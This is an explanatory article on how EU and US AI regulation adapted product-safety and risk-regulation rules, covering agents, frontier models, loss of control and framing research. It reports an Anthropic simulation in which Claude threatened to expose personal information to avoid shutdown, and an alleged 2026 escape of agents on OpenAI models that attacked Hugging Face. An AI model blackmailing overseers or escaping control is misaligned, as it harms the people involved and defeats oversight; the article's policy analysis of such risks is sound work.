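# How rules made for earlier technologies shaped AI regulation, and which frontier risks they miss

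## What regulators must decide, and the risks in question

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures seldom write new laws for a new technology. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, points out that the US Congress can usually extend older statutes, and that nuclear weapons were a rare case that no existing law could cover. For AI, lawmakers have mostly adapted rules first written for consumer products, personal data, social media and medicines, and more recently rules for nuclear plants, laboratories and securities firms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the clearest example. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe it as a product safety law at its core, aimed at predictive systems, to which the drafters later added separate provisions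 for general-purpose models.

How well rules borrowed from earlier technologies work depends on the AI system. For example, a software firm might sell employers a CV-screening tool that takes in job applications and returns a ranked list. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so before the sale the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, document it, test its accuracy and provide for human oversight. An inspector knows that the people at risk are applicants and that the likely harm is an unfair rejection, and can measure how often this happens by running the tool on a thousand old applications.

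Suppose a small company gives an AI agent a browser, an email account and a payment card, and tells it to cut the company's computing bill. Over two days the agent opens accounts with suppliers, writes and runs code, and negotiates by email with another company's agent. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and the firm that sold the agent did not know this customer would want them. The people they affect may never have heard of either company. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, because that status depends partly on the use the provider intends. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would narrow this gap by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses. But even if the agent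 fell under the recruitment rules because somebody might use it for hiring, those rules are mostly about the quality of hiring decisions. They have little bearing on whether the agent guesses a supplier's password while trying to lower the bill.

### The systems and the risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is, and its GPT-6 Astra was one in the autumn of 2026. The term is awkward to use in a statute because it describes how a model compares with others at the time, rather than a fixed level of ability.

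An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps toward a goal, with limited human supervision. Developers usually build one by connecting a model to tools, such as a browser or a programming environment. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the agent found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and at one point proposed to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

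Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside its own company, before or without releasing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research output, which is too generous because the figure counts running time, not results. Outsiders have trouble getting even this much information. The nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

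Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges one such case, also involving internal use, in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

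Definitions of "loss of control" vary widely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior, which might be true of many existing products. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date." On the loosest reading, it covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails.

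The same paper sets out a scale from Apollo Research that seems more useful to a lawyer than any single threshold. "Deviation" covers harm that falls short of national consequences. A "bounded" loss of control causes grave damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as such an event can get. An authority can order a company to shut down or repair a system that has deviated, and perhaps one whose damage is still bounded. Nobody can carry out that order once the loss is strict, so any help from the law has to come beforehand.

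Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over important decisions to AI systems because competitors do or because they have come to trust the systems' judgment. In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues focus instead on the active form, where the system's own behavior undermines oversight.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. For example, a fraudster has an agent write and send ten thousand phishing emails, and the agent does exactly what its user wants. In an ordinary malfunction, nobody wants the result, but the people in charge can correct it once they notice. The metal cubes were a malfunction, and Anthropic could have corrected the prices or shut the system down at any time.

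These risks can overlap. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked in a simulated company with a broad goal and access to internal emails, from which it learned that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information unless they changed their minds. This was not a loss of control, because the company was simulated and the researchers were in charge throughout, but it would have been one in a real firm if a manager had given in. Misuse can also lead to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly agentic systems which then operate beyond human control. Those people could still be held responsible under criminal law, but they might be no more able to stop the system than anyone else.

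### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents can now complete software and research tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, if somebody can check the answer. The main evidence comes from METR, which gives models a large set of tasks and rates each one by how long a human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest round, published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, though most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

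Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year before.

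EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's rough estimates of how often its agents finish a researcher's assignment with no human help. Between March and October, the share rose from 23 to 46 percent for assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

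Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from company data. By Faisal's account of Naam's figures, if an agent must succeed 80 percent of the time, it can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The stricter standard explains some of the gap between 16 minutes and a week, but not most of it. METR's headline number is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When Naam uses 80 percent for both, the estimate extrapolated from METR's chart is nearly nine hours, still 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. Real assignments are evidently much messier than test tasks.

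This should reassure regulators less than it might reassure a buyer, who can put off the purchase. An agent that fails at a task has still acted on real computers, accounts and people during the attempt.

### From the 2021 proposal to December 2026

The drafters of the AI Act finished their work before agents of this kind were in wide use. The main events run as follows.

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act.
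- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, which President Trump revokes in January 2025.
- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, with its duties due to start in stages.
- August 2025: the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, and the Commission approves a voluntary code of practice for meeting them.
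- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a law on frontier models.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- June 2026: the European Parliament and the Council postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts its own frontier law, SB 315. In the same month comes the attack on Hugging Face.
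- September 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.
- November 2026: California's attorney general sues OpenAI over the attack, as Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports.

In early December 2026, the rules for the CV-screening tool are still a year from taking effect, more than five years after the Commission first proposed them.

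### Six questions

A regime is a body of rules together with the authorities that enforce it, such as medicines law and the US Food and Drug Administration. Regimes differ enormously in detail, but every one of them has to answer the same six questions:

1. What object do the rules cover?
2. What event starts the duty?
3. Who bears the duty?
4. What counts as harm?
5. When does control apply: before that event, after it, or all the time?
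6. What can the authority do?

For a toaster sold in the EU, the object is electrical equipment, which here means nearly anything that runs off household current. The event is placing on the market, which happens when someone first makes the product available in the EU. The manufacturer has most of the duty, and the importer and the shop have lighter duties. Harm means danger to people, domestic animals or property, such as a kitchen fire, and does not include poor performance alone.

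Control comes mainly before the sale. A toaster's manufacturer may carry out its own conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark found on most European appliances. Once the toaster is on sale, national inspectors can buy one and test it. If it is dangerous, they can order the manufacturer to correct the fault, withdraw the model from shops or recall those already sold.

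These answers work because of facts about toasters that don't need stating. The toaster in a kitchen has the same design as the one the manufacturer tested, and it does the same thing in every kitchen. It stays where its owner put it, so the manufacturer can find it in a recall. A faulty prototype endangers hardly anyone outside the factory, so applying the law only from the point of sale adds little risk.

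A CV-screening tool resembles a toaster in most of these respects, and the answers that suit a toaster also suit it tolerably well, but an agent is much less like a toaster. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be assigned to well-defined human roles. These assumptions are harder to sustain for an agent that picks up new tools and tasks during use. A frontier model that its developer uses only in-house may also cause harm before the event that triggers the duty.

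## How a comparison with an earlier technology becomes a rule

Rules written for household appliances can end up applying to software even if nobody thinks the two are alike. Suppose a government wants to regulate CV-screening tools. A minister compares them with medical devices and concludes that somebody should test them before sale. This is an analogy, a comparison with a known technology or legal problem that helps people decide how to treat a new one. A drafter then copies definitions from an existing product law because judges already know what they mean. Legal scholars call this kind of copying a legal transplant, and a drafter can do it without considering whether the two products are alike. The ministry may have chosen product law because it already had product inspectors, or because the constitution gave it no other power to act. This is path dependence, in which existing institutions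 and legal powers limit what a legislature can enact.

If a rule fits badly because of the minister's analogy, a better analogy might solve the problem. But better analogies will achieve little if the cause was a lack of legal power, at least until somebody changes the constitution.

A metaphor is looser than an analogy. It describes one thing as another, as when people call an AI model a "black box," and it need not lead to a legal conclusion. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways. Maas keeps the term "foundational metaphor" for a comparison so deeply embedded in policy that people may no longer notice it is a comparison. "Frontier model" may be becoming one. Maas points out that "frontier" suggests danger and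 opportunity, and perhaps a wild place with little oversight, but few people who draft frontier AI laws probably have the American West in mind.

### Five stages and 55 comparisons

Maas argues that comparisons can affect a technology at five stages, and gives examples of each.

1. *Innovation.* The phrase "computer on wheels" may have helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors canceled its EV1.
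2. *Research on the technology's effects.* The analogy between software code and legal texts encouraged lawyers to study what code means for society as well as how it works.
3. *The regulatory agenda.* Vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. Similar efforts against "killer robots" have had less success.
4. *Policymaking.* Early debates about nanotechnology drew heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms.
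5. *Legislation and court rulings.* People suing the makers of AI image generators called the products "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of pictures. Others replied that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would help the makers' defense.

The evidence is better for some of these than for others. The image generator complaints make clear what legal conclusion the word "collage" is meant to support. It is much harder to know whether the phrase "computer on wheels" kept engineers interested or just appealed to those who already were.

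Maas also collects 55 ways that experts, officials and the public have described AI, and sorts them into five groups by what each emphasizes.

| Emphasis | Example | Where it directs a regulator's attention |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An IT product | Procurement and product safety rules |
| How it works | An agent | Its goals and incentives, and harm from agents interacting |
| How people relate to it | An animal | Who is liable for it, and whether it deserves protection |
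| What people use it for | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states, and proliferation |
| Its side effects | An environmental pollutant | Energy use and the supply chain |

Maas's list does not count how often lawmakers use each description or trace each one to a statute, and some entries, such as "field of science," are hardly comparisons. Still, an official who calls AI a product has passed over dozens of alternatives, probably without considering them. Maas warns that calling AI a product draws attention away from risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.

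### The internet as a space and as a road

In the 1990s people called the internet both "cyberspace" and the "information superhighway," and the two names suggested different roles for government. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes, explains that a superhighway implies national funding and federal regulation, and emphasizes speed and commerce. "Cyberspace" is more ambiguous, so people who wanted opposite policies could both use it. It could mean a new frontier beyond the reach of any state, or one more territory with property rights and a government.

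The strongest example of these names influencing policy is military. For over a decade, the US armed forces treated cyberspace as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and affected how international law applies to cyber operations. This is plausible, since a military organized by domain will tend to want a command for a new one. But the Pentagon had computer networks to defend anyway, and it might well have set up something similar if the word had never caught on.

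A popular comparison does not always become a rule. The phrase "information superhighway" was widely used for several years, but the US government left private companies to own and run most of the internet, whereas governments own and run the interstate highways.

### Why lawyers reason by analogy

Courts have less choice than legislatures about whether to compare a new technology with an earlier one. A judge cannot refuse to decide a dispute because it involves a new technology, and in common law countries such as the United States and England, judges are supposed to treat like cases alike. Maas reports that when US courts heard censorship cases about search engines in the mid-2000s, they tended to compare the engines with newspaper editorials, which they already knew how to deal with. Similarly, whether US platform immunity covers a chatbot may depend on whether judges find the chatbot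 more like a search engine or an author.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that analogies are useful because judges often disagree about basic principles but can still agree that a case resembles an earlier one. He called this an "incompletely theorized agreement." For example, one judge may think that copyright exists to reward artists, and another that it exists to give the public more art. They can still agree on whether an image generator is like a collage without settling that disagreement.

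Legislators and diplomats have similar reasons to avoid starting from first principles, especially if reopening an old bargain might mean losing it. Maas adds that extending an existing law often takes less work than writing a new one, and that people tend to see new things in terms of familiar ones and to be more comfortable with the law they have.

People who agree not to discuss a rule's purpose may fail to notice when the rule no longer serves that purpose. Crootof and fellow law professor BJ Ard, whom Maas also quotes, warn that an analogy can achieve its immediate aim while hiding important differences in how a technology is built, how people use it, and what happens later. The resulting misunderstanding may last a long time.

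In the debate about publishing AI models that people might misuse, for example, some researchers compare publication with disclosing a software flaw. Disclosure has traditionally helped the defenders, because the software's maker can issue a patch. But AI systems can also exploit social weaknesses, such as many people's readiness to believe a well-written letter that seems to come from their bank. Maas notes that these weaknesses may be much harder to fix than software, or impossible, so publication may not favor the defenders.

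Writing a precise technical definition instead of using a comparison does not remove the danger. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" using thresholds that, according to Maas, allowed far too little for changes in the technology. The Outer Space Treaty bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could place them in space without technically putting them in orbit. In both cases the law's wording no longer matched its goal, a problem Maas calls "governance misspecification."

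### The choice to regulate risk

Risk regulation is perhaps the most important idea that AI law has borrowed, and it does not come from any one technology. Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that lawmakers made a choice when they treated AI harms as risks, meaning harms that have not happened yet. Kaminski calls risk regulation a legal transplant with several possible origins and identifies at least four models of it, which differ in how they handle accountability. Each model brings "policy baggage," Kaminski's term for the tools and problems it acquired in other fields.

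There are good reasons for the choice. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, also by Kaminski, observes that AI harms tend to be systemic and large in scale, that their causes are hard to prove, and that some have not happened yet. These features make it hard for victims to sue. An applicant whom a CV-screening tool ranks 400th out of 500 may never learn that software was involved, let alone prove that a fairer tool would have led to an interview. An inspector with a thousand old applications might find a pattern that no single applicant could see.

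However, this approach assumes that somebody can estimate the harm and decide how much of it is acceptable. This is reasonable enough for an error rate, but harder for the indignity of having a machine judge one's working life, because people disagree about whether this is a harm and nobody knows how to measure it. Kaminski considers contested and unquantifiable harms an inherent difficulty of risk regulation, and also criticizes how few opportunities it gives the public to be heard. Risk regulation counts applicants as part of a percentage, while another kind of law might have let them sue.

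Kaminski also thinks that lawmakers borrowed mainly the milder tools. In the Lawfare paper, Kaminski calls the emerging law "light-touch." It relies on impact assessments and on companies reducing their own risks, and mostly leaves out liability, individual rights, licensing, substantive standards and measures that apply after a product reaches the market. The complaint is fair, because risk regulation doesn't have to be mild. It can mean having a company fill in a form about its own software, or having a government refuse to let a nuclear reactor start up.

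### Experiments on metaphors and policy

Psychologists can test whether a comparison changes what people want from the law, although the best-known experiments are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same statistics. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group's answers favored enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group's. The rest favored social reforms such as better schools.

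In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, and the figures were still 71 and 54 percent. Most participants credited the statistics for their answer, and hardly any thought the metaphor had affected it. The effect disappeared when participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, so having the word in mind was not enough. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), by the same researchers, found that metaphors still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own.

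In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) then failed to find the effect in four experiments, the largest with 1,026 participants. They added a neutral version of the report, which called crime a "problem," and in two of the experiments they also asked participants for their views before they read it. Support for enforcement rose after participants read any version. On a scale from 0 to 2, it went from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans. A study without the neutral version and the question beforehand could not have detected this.

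Thibodeau and Boroditsky traced the disagreement to one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), they report that Americans rated these programs closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform in 2014. Steen and colleagues had followed the older classification and counted them as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from the largest of the four experiments with data from a new one and reclassified neighborhood watch as social reform. With that change, 34.0 percent of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of the virus group.

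A result that depends on reclassifying one answer is a little suspect, especially since the combined data pointed the other way under the old classification. A further experiment that left out the ambiguous policy provides better evidence. Its 521 participants had to choose between more police patrols and education reform, and 61.0 percent of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of the virus group.

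The effect is therefore probably real, but much smaller than it first appeared. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a metaphor could make more difference than political party. In the experiment with two options, the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, while the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22. The effect on legislators is hard to predict, because they may hear the same comparison for years, which could strengthen its effect, but they also hear from lobbyists who are paid to attack it.

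Recent work on AI gives even less support for large effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 718 Americans before and after they read about language models or recommendation systems. Some texts used human-like language, such as saying that models "think," and others described the same facts without it. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, or whether safety testing works.

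Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But the articles contained arguments as well as comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the change the nuclear analogy caused.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms in policy can make developers seem less responsible. Hou and colleagues found no sign of this effect among the public. Their finding does not quite refute the argument, since a careless word in a procurement contract may have legal effects even if it changes no reader's opinion.

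The closest thing to a test of whether AI metaphors affect support for regulation is a set of surveys of 7,867 US adults, described in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by FrameWorks Institute, a communications research group. Some respondents read that AI "amplifies" bias, and others read that it breaks data into "shreds" and tapes them back together. Respondents then rated policies such as requiring federal approval of training data. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the group's advice to campaigners, recommends comparing AI to an amplifier or an echo.

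These surveys have two problems as evidence about metaphors. The researchers compared people who read each message with a group that read nothing, so any difference might come from the information in the message rather than its metaphor, much as reading about crime affected people in the study by Steen and colleagues. The surveys also ended in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT.

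Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and grouped nearly 12,000 answers into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain and a thief. Together with how warm, competent and human-like the answers made AI sound, these metaphors accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. But people who already distrust AI are more likely to call it a thief, so the metaphor may result from distrust rather than cause it. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, more generally criticizes researchers who study political metaphors for defining their terms inconsistently and sometimes basing causal claims on experiments from other fields.

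None of these experiments tests whether hearing AI compared to a medicine, say, makes people more willing to require approval before AI is sold, though that is the question that matters most for AI law.

### Telling a cause from a decoration

To learn why a legislature passed a particular law, one has to look at that law's history, because even a perfect experiment on the public would not explain the legislature's decision.

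The drafting record is the natural place to start when judging whether a comparison shaped a rule. If officials discussed the comparison before they chose the rule, and gave it as a reason, it may well have been a cause. It probably had no effect if the rule was already in the draft when somebody first made the comparison. Speeches on the day of the vote are poor evidence, because by then politicians are mostly explaining a decision they have already made. It also helps to look for a comparison that people dropped during drafting, because if the rule stayed the same without it, the comparison cannot have had much influence.

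A law's legal basis can reveal path dependence. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and they give it no general power to make technology safe. The AI Act's opening lines cite the treaty articles on the single market and on data protection. The European Commission therefore had a strong reason to propose a law about selling products across borders, whatever it thought AI resembled.

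Copied wording is the easiest evidence of borrowing to check. Under the AI Act, a company can make a system available on the market "whether in return for payment or free of charge," and the same phrase appears in the EU's 2008 template for product laws. It is very unlikely that two sets of drafters arrived at it independently. But the match doesn't show why the AI Act's drafters used the earlier text. They may have believed its approach suited AI, or they may have just found it convenient.

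The figures of speech in the AI Act are less useful. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent academic work, reports that researchers who searched the Act found rather bland ones, such as a journey, a war and a tool. It does not mention products among them. Perhaps the comparison with products had become a foundational metaphor in Maas's sense, and the drafters had stopped making it and were simply writing product law.

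Comparing countries can help separate the effects of ideas from those of institutions. If an idea is enough to produce a rule, countries that share the idea should end up with similar rules even when their institutions differ. Kaminski observes that lawmakers in both the United States and the European Union turned to risk regulation for AI. Yet the United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. This suggests that the idea of risk regulation was not enough to produce the Act, and that the EU's existing product law and its power over the single market were important too. The test is weak, though, because there are few countries to compare and their politics differ in many other ways. Countries also copy from one another, so even two identical laws might only show that one government copied the other.

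A comparison that played no part in drafting a rule can still matter later. When a court decides what it means to place an AI agent on the market, the lawyers will look up how earlier courts read that phrase in cases about ordinary products. The judges will then have to consider how far the agent is like those products, even if the drafters copied the phrase only to save time.

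## Product safety: AI as a product placed on the market

The idea of placing a product on the market comes from the New Legislative Framework, a template the EU adopted in 2008 for its laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. The approach behind it dates from the mid-1980s. Before then, European governments tried to agree on the technical details of each product, which could take so long that the details were out of date by the time they finished. Since then, EU product laws have mostly stated the results a manufacturer must achieve and left engineers to work out how.

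### From essential requirements to recall

The rules for toasters follow this template, but toys show better how each step works.

1. *Essential requirements.* The law sets a goal. Parts of a toy for children under three, for instance, must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale.
2. *Harmonized standards.* At the Commission's request, private standards organizations decide how to test for that goal. The toy standard uses a cylinder about as wide as a small child's throat, and a part that fits inside it fails. Manufacturers may ignore the standard, but those who follow it get a "presumption of conformity," which means that the authorities must treat the toy as lawful unless they can show otherwise.
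3. *Conformity assessment.* The manufacturer may assess the toy alone if it has followed standards that cover all the toy's hazards. If not, it must send an example to a notified body, an independent testing organization that a national authority has approved.
4. *CE mark.* Once the toy has its CE mark, the manufacturer can sell it in all 27 member states without a second round of tests.
5. *Market surveillance.* National inspectors check toys that are already on sale, and the manufacturer must tell them if it discovers a danger.
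6. *Recall.* If a toy is dangerous, the authorities have the same powers as they do over a toaster, up to a recall.

No public authority has to approve the toy before it goes on sale. The 2008 template, quoted by Kaminski and Selbst, says the manufacturer is "best placed" to carry out the assessment because it knows its own design and production process in detail. Medicines law, by contrast, does not treat drug companies as best placed to assess their own products.

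The AI Act applies the same steps to high-risk systems. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the business that uses it.

| Step | Where it appears in the AI Act | What it means for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | Articles 8 to 15 | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
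| Harmonized standards | Article 40 | Presumption of conformity for providers that follow them |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | A check by the provider or by a notified body, depending on the system |
| CE mark | Articles 47 and 48 | A signed declaration, and a mark that can be digital |
| Market surveillance | Articles 72 to 74 | Monitoring and incident reports by the provider, and access to documents and data for the authorities |
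| Recall | Articles 20 and 79 | Correcting, disabling, withdrawing or recalling the system |

As with a toaster, the duties start when a provider first supplies a system in the EU. The Act adds a second event, "putting into service," which includes a company's first use of a system it built for itself. A supermarket chain that writes its own CV-screening software therefore has to meet the same requirements as a firm that sells such software. The Act does not cover systems that exist purely for scientific research and development, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. It also excludes most testing before either event.

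### Why the Commission chose product law

The AI Act cites Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a single-market article that lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that trade works better. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced the condition about trade. In 2000 it annulled a ban on tobacco advertising that extended to posters, parasols and ashtrays, partly because banning these did not help trade in them.

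In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission argued for the law on trade grounds. It said that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, which would probably fragment the single market and leave companies unsure of the law. Article 1 of the final Act lists promoting the uptake of AI alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst suggest that the EU may have wanted mainly to attract AI business and only secondarily to protect its citizens.

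But Article 114 cannot explain why the AI Act uses the CE mark, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rests on the same article and is not a product safety law. The Commission also considered other ways to regulate AI, including a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and mandatory rules for every AI system regardless of risk.

The Commission probably chose the product safety approach largely because it was convenient. AI was already going into machines and medical devices, which had their own safety checks, and the Commission proposed adding the new requirements to those checks to avoid duplication. Once it had decided to treat the software in a surgical robot this way, it could easily extend the same procedure to software sold alone. The Commission also had little else to build on, because the AI Act had no predecessor. Kaminski and Selbst contrast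 it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which replaced a 1995 directive and followed national laws that went back to the 1970s.

### Risk tiers and intended purpose

The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a short list of uses, including social scoring. High-risk uses are lawful but must go through the product safety procedure. The tier below is subject only to transparency rules. For example, people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds hardly any new duties for most other software.

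An AI system can fall into the high-risk tier in two ways. Annex I lists existing product laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party check. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and border control. The Commission can add uses within these areas without the full legislative process, but it cannot add a ninth area.

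Whether Annex III covers an AI system depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider." The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents are the evidence of that purpose. Product law needs a concept like this because nobody can test a product for every conceivable use. A company that makes a model train for ten-year-olds can test it with ten-year-olds in mind, but it also has to consider what will happen when a younger child plays with it. The AI Act calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse."

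The same program can therefore belong to different tiers. Software that infers people's emotions is banned in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, but is classed as high-risk in most other places.

Companies may find it hard to tell which tier their AI uses fall into. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI uses under the draft Act and could not clearly classify nearly 40 percent of them. Those uses may not all be high-risk, but companies might have to pay a lawyer to find out, and different lawyers might give different answers.

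The uncertainty may be smaller now, because appliedAI worked from a draft and the European Commission has since tried to explain the final text. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, three months after the deadline, and run to more than 450 paragraphs. They contain many examples but are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the text authoritatively.

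### Selling a CV-screening tool

The firm with the CV-screening tool should have less trouble than most working out whether its tool is high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the recruitment entry in Annex III specifically mentions CV screening. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft guidelines treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, and apply the employment rules to freelancers and platform workers too. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it.

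Article 6 lets a provider opt out if its system performs only a minor task, such as putting every CV into the same format. The provider decides this itself, and nobody reviews the decision before the sale. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. But it cannot opt out if the system profiles people, and ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job is clearly profiling.

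The firm must then set up a risk management system and reduce the tool's risks to an "acceptable" level. It might find, for example, that the tool marks down anyone with a gap in their employment, which would hurt people who have taken time off to raise children. Its training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people who will be applying. If the firm cannot detect bias any other way, the Act allows it to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, under strict safeguards. The firm must also build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions that tell employers how accurate the tool is.

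The firm then carries out the conformity assessment itself, checking its quality management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale. No outside body takes part. This is more lenient than the rule for toys, because a toy manufacturer may assess its own work only if it has followed the standards, while the provider of a CV-screening tool may do so even if no standards exist. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems have a rule like the one for toys.

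The firm signs the declaration, adds a CE mark, registers the tool in the EU database and starts selling. The firm must keep the tool's documentation for ten years. Employers that buy the tool have to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the tool is in use. If the tool does not comply with the rules, the authorities can order the firm to correct or withdraw it, and can fine the firm up to €15 million or 3 percent of annual revenue.

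The applicant whom the tool ranks 400th can ask the employer to explain the decision and can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act does not give them a right to sue.

### Product safety and fundamental rights

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2022) call the draft law a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that the law could fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. They examine three familiar problems of law and technology: a mismatch between means and ends, institutional path dependence, and the pacing problem.

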